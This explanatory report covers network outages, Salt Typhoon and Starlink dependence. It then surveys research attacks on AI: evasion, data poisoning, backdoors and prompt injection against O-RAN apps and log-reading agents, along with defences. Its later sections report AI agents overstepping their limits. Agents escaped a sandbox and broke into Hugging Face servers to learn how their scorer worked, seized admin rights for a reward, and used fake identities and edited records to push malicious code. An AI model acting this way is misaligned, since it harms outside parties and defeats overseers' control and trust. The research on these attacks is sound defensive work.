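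On 18 September 2025, a fault during a firewall upgrade again disrupted emergency calls on the Optus network, this time for almost 14 hours. Ordinary voice calls were rerouted and only emergency calls failed, so anyone watching total traffic could easily have missed the fault. According to RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, an independent review counted 605 callers, about three-quarters of whom could not connect, and linked two of the failed calls to deaths. The reviewer found that staff at Optus and its contractor Nokia had chosen the wrong procedures and paid too little attention to alerts. In July 2026 the regulator took Optus to court. ACMA (2026) alleges 1,005 contraventions, each with a maximum penalty of A$250,000, for a theoretical total of about A$251 million.

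The 2025 failure matters most for automated control because it was small. About 450 lost calls would be a tiny share of a national network's daily traffic, so a program rewarded only for overall traffic would have received almost no extra reward for responding.

### Outages that involved AI systems

As of October 2026, no regulator or operator appears to have publicly attributed a telecommunications outage to a machine-learning system or an AI agent. This is limited evidence that no such outage has happened, because operators rarely explain small outages in public and the FCC treats the outage reports that American companies file with it as confidential.

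Cloud companies have disclosed more. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest, attributes a major failure on 20 October 2025 to ordinary automation. Several copies of one program kept the internet addresses of a database service up to date. One copy fell behind and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as obsolete, which left the service with no address. The software could not recover on its own, so engineers had to intervene. Disruption to the many services that depended on the database lasted until the afternoon.

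Machine learning was more directly involved in the failure at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for millions of websites. Cloudflare uses a model to tell human visitors from bots, and sends a new file of the model's input features to all its machines every few minutes. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled that file with duplicate entries. The file exceeded a preset limit of 200 features, and the software that read it crashed on machines around the world. As at Optus, a preset limit turned one bad update into a general failure. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. The model made no bad decision, so this was not an AI error in the usual sense, but Cloudflare had built the model into the path of all that traffic, so a fault in the model's supporting files could stop the network.

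The best candidate for an outage caused by an AI's own action is a disputed case at Amazon. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, change an AWS system the previous December. The agent reportedly chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, which led to a 13-hour interruption. Amazon confirmed an interruption to a tool that shows customers their costs, in one region in China, but blamed user error. It said that an employee had broader permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand.

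Amazon's explanation covers how the agent was able to delete the system but not why the agent chose to delete it, and both accounts can be true. In March 2026, after further reports of outages in its online shop, Amazon acknowledged that in one incident an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal page. No outsider has checked Amazon's statements, and neither case involved a telecommunications network.

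### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is the most common name for a group of hackers who work for the Chinese state and have broken into telecommunications companies around the world. American agencies and their foreign partners described the group's methods in an August 2025 advisory, *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (FBI, 2025). The hackers concentrate on the large backbone routers that carry traffic for whole regions, and on the routers that connect an operator's network to its customers' networks. They also use compromised devices and trusted connections to move into other networks. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, notes that operators often find it difficult to see what is happening on these routers.

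According to the advisory, the intruders had been active since at least 2021, about three years before the first public reports in autumn 2024. They mostly exploited flaws for which manufacturers had already issued fixes. Once inside, they altered access lists on the routers to admit their own addresses, opened additional ways in and captured network traffic that contained administrators' passwords. The intruders could therefore still have a working login after an operator installed the missing fix.

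In November 2024, the FBI and CISA said that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mainly in government and politics. The hackers had also copied information about wiretaps ordered by American courts. The White House later said that nine American telecommunications companies had been affected. ITPro's *FBI warns 'indiscriminate' Salt Typhoon hacking campaign has hit organizations* reported that the campaign had reached organisations in more than 80 countries by August 2025.

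The advisory lists military infrastructure among the targets but does not name the networks. The best-documented military case is the Army National Guard of one American state. According to a Department of Homeland Security memo, which NBC News reported in July 2025, Salt Typhoon "extensively compromised" the Guard's network between March and December 2024. The hackers obtained administrators' credentials, network diagrams and data exchanged with Guard networks in every other state. The memo gave no evidence that they had disrupted operations, but the stolen material would help them break into the other states' networks.

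It is unclear whether the operators have removed the intruders. AT&T and Verizon said their networks were clear around the end of 2024. In February 2026, however, an FBI official said the threat was ongoing, and Norway's security service reported that the group had compromised network devices in Norwegian organisations. The same month, Senator Maria Cantwell complained that AT&T and Verizon had prevented Congress from seeing outside assessments of their security. Without those assessments, the public must rely on the companies' own statements.

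All of this is espionage, and no government has accused Salt Typhoon of shutting a network down, but its access would probably allow it to. The filter that Rogers staff deleted in 2022 was an access list on a router, and the hackers have been editing such lists. An intruder who can do that could deliberately cause a failure like the one at Rogers, at a time of their choosing. The same access would also let an intruder falsify the measurements that a network's AI relies on, a danger that researchers have so far examined mainly in laboratories.

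### Starlink as a military dependency

Armed forces can also lose a network because of a decision or fault at the company that owns it. Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, is the clearest example. Ukrainian forces have relied on it since the first weeks of the Russian invasion in 2022 to watch drone video, direct artillery and steer some uncrewed boats.

In September 2022, Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive boats that depended on Starlink. Musk refused an urgent Ukrainian request to enable coverage near the coast, where it had never been active, according to Walter Isaacson's correction to his 2023 biography of Musk. Isaacson had originally written that Musk ordered engineers to switch coverage off. In both versions, the owner of a private company decided whether the operation could go ahead.

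Reuters reported the second episode in July 2025, citing people familiar with the order. They said Musk had told an engineer to cut coverage in areas including part of the Kherson region during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. At least 100 terminals lost their connection, drones watching Russian troops lost contact, and an attempt to surround a Russian position at Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying which parts were wrong. The account is detailed, but it rests on unnamed sources, and nobody has published the order.

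This control over coverage can also help Ukraine. After Russian forces began using smuggled terminals, some of them on attack drones, SpaceX worked with the Ukrainian government in early 2026 to let only registered terminals connect in the country. Russian units lost connections they had come to depend on. SpaceX had the technical means to cut off either army, and its own policy determined which one lost service.

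An unintended outage took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours on 24 July 2025. A SpaceX vice-president attributed it to the failure of internal software services that run the core network. Thousands of satellites were still in orbit and the terminals on the ground were intact, but both depended on that software. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, reported that the service was down along the entire front and that some missions had gone ahead without video. He concluded that his forces needed other means of communication.

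The US Navy had the same problem in a test. Reuters reported in 2026, citing internal Navy documents, that a Starlink outage in August 2025 had left about two dozen uncrewed boats drifting off California for almost an hour, out of contact with their operators. The boats stopped, which is the safer way for such a system to fail in a test. In combat, however, a drifting boat is an easy target, so a navy has the same reason as a drone force to let its craft continue without a link. A second satellite provider would make that less necessary, as long as it did not depend on the same ground stations or software.

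## Experiments that attack the AI itself

An intruder who wants to bring down a network can reconfigure its routers, as the Salt Typhoon hackers probably could have done. Once AI runs part of the network, an intruder can mislead the AI instead. The equipment still works but carries out bad decisions, so an engineer who inspects it finds nothing broken. Researchers have tried this against programs that control radio networks, agents that repair computer systems, software that finds objects in aerial images, and language models.

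### Four kinds of attack

Evasion means altering a trained model's input so that the model gives a wrong answer. For example, soldiers might lay a printed pattern on the roof of a truck so that a drone's software no longer recognises the truck. The attack doesn't change the model, which would still recognise the truck without the pattern.

Data poisoning targets the model earlier, by slipping false examples into its training data. If an attacker relabels a few hundred serious alarms as harmless before an operator trains a fault detector on them, the detector may learn to ignore such alarms.

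A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only when a particular signal, the trigger, appears. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data or by altering the trained model's files. A traffic-steering program with a backdoor might work well for months and then cut connections when one phone switches between two masts in a certain order. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because the testers don't know the trigger and are unlikely to find it by chance.

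Prompt injection works against language models because they receive instructions and data both as text, so they may treat a sentence in the data as an instruction. For example, if a customer's fault report contains the words "the duty engineer has approved a restart", a maintenance agent that reads the report may restart the equipment even though no engineer approved it.

What an experiment shows also depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes white-box attackers, who have the model's full internal details, from black-box attackers, who see only its inputs and outputs. White-box experiments show the most damage an attacker could do. Black-box experiments are usually closer to what an outsider could manage, though they may still assume a good deal of access.

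### Evasion as a mathematical problem

The formal version of evasion is short. Call the model f, its normal input x and the attacker's change δ. Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, look for a change such that:

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The first condition is that the model's answer changes. The second is that the size of the change to the input, ‖δ‖, stays within a limit ε, since a large change would be easy to notice. In a targeted attack, the attacker needs a particular wrong answer t, so the first condition becomes f(x + δ) = t.

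Small changes to an image can fool a classifier because their effects add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave this standard explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Suppose a simple classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports a truck if the total is above zero. One photograph of a truck scores 1.5. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.02 to a pixel is hard to see. But an attacker who makes every pixel brighter or darker by that amount, whichever lowers the total, reduces the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. The score is now −0.5, so the classifier no longer reports a truck.

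Calculating a new change for every input takes time. Attackers can instead look for one universal change, u, that works on most inputs:

f(x + u) ≠ f(x) for at least a share 1 − ζ of inputs, with ‖u‖ ≤ ε

For example, if ζ is 0.1, the same change must fool the model on at least 90% of inputs. A universal change is usually weaker than one made for a single input, but the attacker can prepare it in advance, which was decisive in the tests on mobile networks.

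### Attacks on O-RAN applications

Chiejina and colleagues carried out an early experiment of this kind in 2024. Their malicious xApp launched a white-box attack on another xApp that detects interference and runs on the same RAN intelligent controller (RIC). Losada and colleagues report that a defence called distillation, which trains a second model on the first one's outputs to smooth its decisions, brought accuracy back above 90%.

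Gajjar and colleagues gave their attacker less knowledge. The attacker does not know how the victim works, but their hostile app can read the victim's input data and answers from the RIC's shared data store and can write to that store. O-RAN's rules make this access harder to get. An app needs a certificate signed by the operator, the platform checks that nobody has tampered with the software, and each app is supposed to get only the access its role requires. These checks establish where an app came from but reveal little about what it will do later. Gajjar and colleagues point out that hostile code can lie dormant during the checks, that attackers can compromise an honest vendor, and that most RICs do not monitor how apps behave after installation. Once installed, the app needs only permission to read and write, which a careless operator might grant.

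*Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (Katsis, Karim and Bertino, 2025) also finds gaps in how operators vet outside apps and models, and in how precisely they limit what each may do. A model is especially hard to vet because nobody can tell how it will behave by reading its code.

The first target was again an xApp that detects jamming. It checks a spectrogram, a picture of the radio signal, for interference. If it finds any, it makes the network change how it encodes data, which keeps errors low. The researchers built a small working network from a RIC and three devices that used real radio signals: a radio terminal, a base station and a jammer.

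The researchers trained copies of the detector using its outputs on 3,000 spectrograms. The best copy matched the original's answer 99.6% of the time. They then found changes that fooled a copy and tried them on the original. The table shows the original detector's accuracy under attacks developed on the copy that produced the strongest universal changes. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

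| Limit on the change (ε) | Accuracy under one universal change | Accuracy under changes made for each input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 89% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 22% |

The black-box attacker did almost as well without knowing the detector's design. Using a copy with the same design reduced accuracy to 36%, compared with 37% for a copy with a different design. The size of the change mattered much more. A small universal change did almost no harm, and only the largest one pushed the detector below chance. The attack therefore needed a fairly coarse change, which a program that checked for unusual inputs might have noticed.

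Changes calculated for each input were stronger but too slow. The xApp has to decide within a second, and calculating one change with this copy took four seconds, so 87.5% of the spectrograms would have reached the detector unaltered. The universal change worked better in the test of network service. The detector missed the jammer, so the network kept using a fixed way of encoding data, errors rose and throughput fell. The jamming degraded the signal and the attack on the AI stopped the network from responding, so the attacker needed a transmitter within range as well as an app inside the RIC.

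The second target was an rApp that saves power by switching off extra radio cells when demand is low. Its model was trained on 40 days of load data from a real city's network. The researchers measured the effect on service with a commercial emulator of three wide-area cells and six smaller ones that add capacity. The attack aimed to make the rApp switch cells off at a busy time, which does more harm than a random mistake. With the most effective copy and the largest change, 69% of attempts produced the answer the attacker wanted, and 90% produced some wrong answer. With ε at 0.1, the figures were 15% and 25%.

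In the emulator, the attack switched off two of the six smaller cells at peak hours. Their users moved to a wide-area cell that was already busy, and throughput dropped. A person supervising the rApp might not notice anything suspicious, because the shutdown would look reasonable if her screen drew on the same falsified load data. Power-saving decisions also come minutes or hours apart, so a bad one can last much longer than a mistake by an xApp, and the attacker has more time to prepare.

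The researchers then tried two defences. Distillation, which had worked in 2024, did little here. The attacker had to increase the average distance between original and altered inputs by only 0.05 to succeed again. Their explanation is that distillation hides the clues attackers use to calculate changes, but an attacker with an accurate copy can get those clues from the copy. Adversarial training, which adds doctored examples to the training data, worked better. The researchers produced seven doctored versions of each of 1,500 normal samples, and the attacker then had to increase the distance by 0.16. The attack still succeeded once the distance reached 0.35.

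For the power-saving rApp, the defenders made their doctored examples with the same type of copy the attacker used. A real operator would have to guess which type that was, so the test probably overstated how well the defence works. Gajjar and colleagues also recommend monitoring the shared data for anomalies and auditing permissions regularly, but they tested neither. Removing unnecessary write access looks like the simplest of these remedies, since this version of the attack cannot work without write access.

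### Backdoors in network controllers, and what defences cost

A trained model that an operator buys from a vendor may contain a backdoor. If the model is an xApp trained by reinforcement learning, the backdoor's trigger can be a sequence of events spread over tens or hundreds of steps. Each event looks normal alone, so a filter that checks inputs one at a time will not find the trigger.

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for triggers in a simulator. The program tries sequences of actions that an adversary might take, checks for sharp drops in the model's performance, and concentrates its search on the sequences that do the most damage. It needs no access to the model's internals. In a simulated O-RAN network with well-hidden triggers, it raised the detection rate by more than 61 percentage points over baseline methods. After finding a trigger, it can also monitor for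 that trigger during operation and substitute a safer action.

An operator could use such a search before installing a vendor's model, but a clean result would not prove that the model is safe. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search cannot cover every possible sequence and may miss rare triggers. The search also needs a simulator that resembles the real network closely enough to expose the backdoor.

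Defences also have drawbacks that security papers often leave out. Losada and colleagues measured one, the electricity used by a defence against data poisoning. The defence splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote, so a poisoned example can directly affect only the model trained on it. With 15 parts, the system stayed about 80% accurate even when the attacker had poisoned 40% of the data. The rate of errors the attacker intended was below 1% when up to 15% of the data was poisoned, but reached 28% at the highest level of poisoning.

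More parts gave better protection against the intended errors, but left each model with less to learn from. With 500 parts, accuracy was only about 50%, and training took over 200 watt-hours more than with 15 parts, an increase of just over 10%. Both settings used the defence, so the comparison does not show how much more energy a defended system uses than an undefended one. The researchers used a standard set of small photographs instead of network data. The loss of accuracy may matter more to an operator than the extra electricity, because a model that is wrong half the time is of little use.

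### False telemetry and prompt injection

The O-RAN attacks fed false numbers to narrow programs. AI agents also read text, some of it written by strangers. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues showed in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2025) how such text can compromise agents that manage IT systems. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) lists their study among the papers of the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium, a leading academic conference.

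Such an agent reads telemetry, the logs and measurements that a system produces about itself, to find out what has gone wrong. When a visitor's request to a website fails, the log usually records part of what the visitor sent, so an outsider can put their own words into the log by sending requests that fail. The researchers used this to plant false explanations of the errors, together with a harmful "remedy", where the agent would look for a cause and a fix. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the agents compromised the computer clusters they were supposed to manage.

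This attack needs much less access than the one on O-RAN. The attacker has no app inside the system, no stolen password and no prior knowledge of the system. The attacker instead acts through the agent, which already has permission to change the system.

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence that removes or replaces the parts of the telemetry that outsiders can write. Logs have a regular structure, and an agent seldom needs an outsider's exact words to diagnose a fault, so little useful information is lost. The defence blocked the attacks in their tests without impairing the agent's normal work. It would not help against an intruder who controls a router and falsifies the measurements, since those fields would look normal. The tests used IT systems, not a mobile network.

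No comparable measurement exists yet for the agents that researchers want to put in charge of 6G networks. Gajjar and Shah, who also worked on the O-RAN attacks, describe a possible attack but report no success rate. In their scenario, a malicious sentence in a phone's crash report or a system log reaches the agent along with genuine data, and the agent changes the priority of traffic across the network. They warn that the damage could spread from the radio sites to the core, because the protocol they propose gives agents a common view of both. The AIOps result makes the warning more credible, because the agents in both cases read logs and can act on what they find. How often the attack would succeed depends on safeguards that nobody has tested in this setting.

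One possible safeguard is to limit what the agent can do. *MobiLLM* (Wen, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of agents that respond to attacks on a mobile network. The language model plans the response, but it can act only through functions that people have written and checked, and a person must approve any change to the network's configuration. An injected sentence might still lead the model to choose the wrong function or setting, but could not make it run the attacker's own commands.

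Wen and colleagues did not try to deceive their agents, but their results still show how much depends on the person who approves the plans. They tested the system five times on each of ten recorded cases. The system's top three suggestions included the correct type of countermeasure 94% of the time, but it used the right tool in only 64% of runs. In one case, an attacker tricks a phone into revealing its permanent identity. The system proposed turning on a protection that starts only after the point at which this attack happens. The plan was useless but sounded sensible, and an approver would have needed to know the order of steps in the connection protocol to reject it.

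### Camouflage against aerial image recognition

An attacker in the field can only change an object or its surroundings, not the photograph a drone takes of it. The change has to keep working as the drone's height and angle, the light and the weather vary. Many published attacks on aerial image recognition avoid this difficulty by altering digital images, so they are weaker evidence of what would happen in real operations.

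In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (2020), den Hollander and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, digitally placed patterns over large objects such as aircraft in aerial images. A pattern that covered only a small part of an object could stop the detector from finding it. This would be useful to an air force, since a bomber is hard to cover with a net. But the test was digital, so it did not account for fading, creases or glare from the sun on a real pattern.

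Du, Chen and colleagues tested the attack outdoors in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022). They printed patterns, put them on or beside real cars and photographed the cars from above. The patterns made the detector significantly worse at finding the cars. This is better evidence that the method works outside a computer, but neither the cars nor the detector was military, and the researchers knew which detector they had to fool. A satellite would also photograph the pattern from much farther away, through more air and with fewer pixels.

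Armies may already be using cruder versions of these attacks. In 2023, satellite images showed that Russia had covered some of its bombers with car tyres. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it difficult for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. Neither side has published a test of how well this works. If it does work, it is because few aircraft in the training images had tyres on their wings, so the method requires neither a copy of the model nor any calculation.

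*Four Battlegrounds* (2023), by Paul Scharre, recounts the best-known military trial, which also involved improvisation but took place on the ground. Engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent several days training a robot to detect approaching people by observing US Marines. They then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another dressed as a fir tree. The system had learned to recognise people walking, and the Marines no longer looked like that. This was one informal trial of a prototype, so it gives no failure rate for systems in service. But the Marines were realistic opponents in that they knew almost nothing about the software.

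As of October 2026, no armed force appears to have published how often attacks succeed against a recognition system it uses in the field. Secrecy is an obvious reason, but armed forces may also have had few such results to publish. In 2025, DARPA started a programme called SABER to build a team that can test battlefield AI by attacking it under operational conditions, which suggests the Pentagon did not consider its existing tests sufficient.

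### Poisoned documents in the training of shared models

Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the public internet, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of this text to plant a backdoor. On that assumption, the attack would become harder as models grew, because bigger models train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team mixed a fixed number of poisoned documents,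 which paired a trigger phrase with random text, into each set.

They chose a harmless backdoor. The model was supposed to produce gibberish when the trigger phrase appeared and work normally otherwise. The researchers could easily measure success by comparing how random the model's output was with and without the phrase.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, but 100 were not reliably enough at any. The 250 documents contained roughly 420,000 tokens, or 0.007% of the smallest training set and 0.00016% of the largest. One person could write that many web pages. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest set would take about 155,000 documents of the same length, which would be a conspicuous campaign.

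The number probably stays constant because ordinary text never contains the trigger phrase, so no amount of it contradicts what the model learns about the phrase from the poisoned documents. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. Armies and telecommunications operators may fine-tune a general model on their own records, and an insider or intruder could add poisoned documents to those records.

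The study leaves several questions open. The largest models in use are much bigger than 13 billion parameters. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that made a model write subtly unsafe network settings might need more examples or might not work at all. The attacker must get the documents past the developer's filters, and the backdoor must survive the later training that commercial models go through. Somebody must also put the trigger in front of the model once it is in use. With an agent that reads logs, this may be easy for the same reason that prompt injection is.

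If those obstacles can be overcome, the same trigger phrase might work on every system built on the poisoned model, military or civilian.

### What laboratory success says about fielded systems

Each experiment shows that an attack is possible with a certain kind of access. How worried an operator should be depends on who could get that access. False telemetry requires the least, since anyone who can send a request to the system can try it. Poisoning requires publishing text or gaining access to an organisation's own records. The O-RAN attacks require a hostile app inside the RIC with enough permissions to falsify data. An attacker with that much access might find it simpler to change the network directly, though misleading another app could be harder to trace.

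RAND, an American research organisation, made this kind of assessment for the US military in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined attacks that hide objects from recognition software and concluded that many were impractical, because the attacker would need to know too much about the model or would have no realistic way to deliver the altered input. Ordinary concealment was often cheaper and more effective. The tyres and the cardboard box fit this conclusion.

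Two developments may have weakened it since then. Armies now put recognition models on cheap drones, and some of these land intact on the enemy's side of the front. An enemy who can extract the model from a captured drone has white-box access and can test camouflage against it as often as they like. An army that builds its software on a freely available model also gives the enemy a good copy to start from, even if no drone is captured. Encrypting the model on board would help with the first problem but not the second.

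Reports of successful defences need similar caution, because researchers usually test a defence against attacks that already exist. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks, using new attacks designed for each one. The original papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The defences for O-RAN and for telemetry may do better, but nobody outside the original teams appears to have tested them this way.

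An attack that deceives the AI will also deceive a human supervisor who sees only the same data, and she may approve a harmful action even after careful thought. To catch the attack, she needs information from a source that the attacker has not reached, such as a second sensor, a separate set of measurements or a call to someone at the site. An operator can arrange these checks without knowing which kind of attack to expect, but each one takes time, and a person has no time to make them when a control program acts within a second.

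## AI agents that exceeded their permission

An AI agent can also do damage when nobody is trying to deceive it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not told them to do this, and no outsider had planted instructions through prompt injection. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a technical report and let outside researchers read the agents' records.

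### The Hugging Face break-in, July 2026

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can attack software through a particular flaw. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, most of the activity came from an unreleased research model trained to persist at difficult tasks. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can buy. Both ran without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in OpenAI's products and without the separate model that reviews risky actions in those products.

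On 8 July, agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and some reached the internet. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later studied the agents' records with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

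The investigators inferred the agents' motive from the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked. Many of the tasks were impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. The agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks, but they assumed the automatic scorer would check their records and reject such answers. METR concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI had not set up any check of the agents' records.

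The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time still joined in. Some sacrificed their own tasks to run experiments for the others, so the pursuit of a high score does not fully explain their behaviour. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents through an official tool, and thinks the habit carried over. METR adds that agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. One agent coordinated much of the earlier work but sent only about a tenth of all the assignments, so a supervisor watching any single agent would have seen only a small part of the operation.

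OpenAI had several warnings. In May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded an internal service. After finding that agents had gained administrator rights over the service, staff took it offline and repaired it. They resumed the tests on 7 July, and a day later agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on these signs. OpenAI concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response.

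Hugging Face ended the attack by cutting off the intruders on 13 July, and disclosed it three days later. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, agents took control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure and set off an alert. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. They stopped the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. OpenAI could have ended the runs at any time, but for nine days after the attack began it did not know that it needed to.

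The two reports agree on the main events, though METR's is not fully independent. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions with METR and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment and reported no undisclosed redactions that mattered to its conclusions. A bigger weakness is that METR had three people and six days to examine more than a thousand very long records, too many for them to read. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse the records. METR found errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them.

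Agents also behaved this way outside hacking tests. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files that it could not open, and it tried unsuccessfully to break through to the internet. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular time. It took administrator rights over its machine to change the time and received a reward for doing so. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model, which meant that training had strengthened behaviour OpenAI did not want.

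OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have made a large difference. Preliminary results from its own later experiments suggest that the software and standing instructions it gives customers could cut the rate at which agents compromised outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A hundredfold cut may still be too little for an operator that runs tens of thousands of agents. If 700 agents would otherwise have attacked, about seven still would, though seven might not achieve what 700 did together.

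### The UK AI Security Institute's test runs

About a week after OpenAI traced the break-in to its agents, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations.

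In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's general security monitoring noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

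Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

It is debatable how clear the agents' permission was. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the simulated networks the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but did not explain what the agents could do on the open internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means. But agents also exceeded their permission in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, and few employers would think they needed a written rule against fake identities. AISI could not establish when the agents recognised that they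 were dealing with real people. The behaviour was new to AISI, which had reported in December 2025 that none of the models it tested showed harmful spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) lists two further cases. Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during tests, after a configuration error left a test environment connected to the internet. In September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent had opened both public and non-public files. Albanese's confirmation makes the access fairly certain, but does not show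 what the agent was trying to do.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI also tested whether the model would attack the software supply chain, meaning code that other people's programs depend on, when this was outside its task. The test was a simulation based partly on earlier incidents. It involved no live system, and the cyber filters were again off. AISI published the results on 28 September 2026. Of two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%.

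AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on targets outside that scope. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. An operator who expects agents to ask before acting therefore needs someone to give them a clear yes or no.

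According to AISI, the main limitation is that the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. OpenAI reports the opposite trend from its own evaluations, in which GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The findings could both be right, because a company's broad tests may show an improvement on average while a scenario built around a known failure shows that this failure has become more common.

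Part of the increase may also reflect skill. The share of runs with a completed attack is the share in which the model attempts one multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed:

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

Suppose, for illustration, that both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol would have succeeded in about one attempt in five and GPT-6 Astra in nearly all, so the share of runs with a completed attack would have risen more than fourfold even though both models attempted attacks equally often. Greater skill probably does not explain the whole increase, because AISI found that GPT-6 Astra also had a higher overall rate of unsanctioned attack activity, some of which, such as posting comments from fake accounts, requires little technical ability.

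### What the network-attack ranges measure

AISI measures ability separately by telling agents to attack simulated networks, which it calls ranges. Success on a range shows what a model can do when told to attack, but is no evidence that it would attack without being told to.

One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish it, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Another range simulates an industrial control system, such as the equipment that runs a power station or waterworks. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Safety News* relays a report that Claude Mythos completed it in about 3 of 10 attempts in May 2026, but says it had not checked the figures against AISI's own publication.

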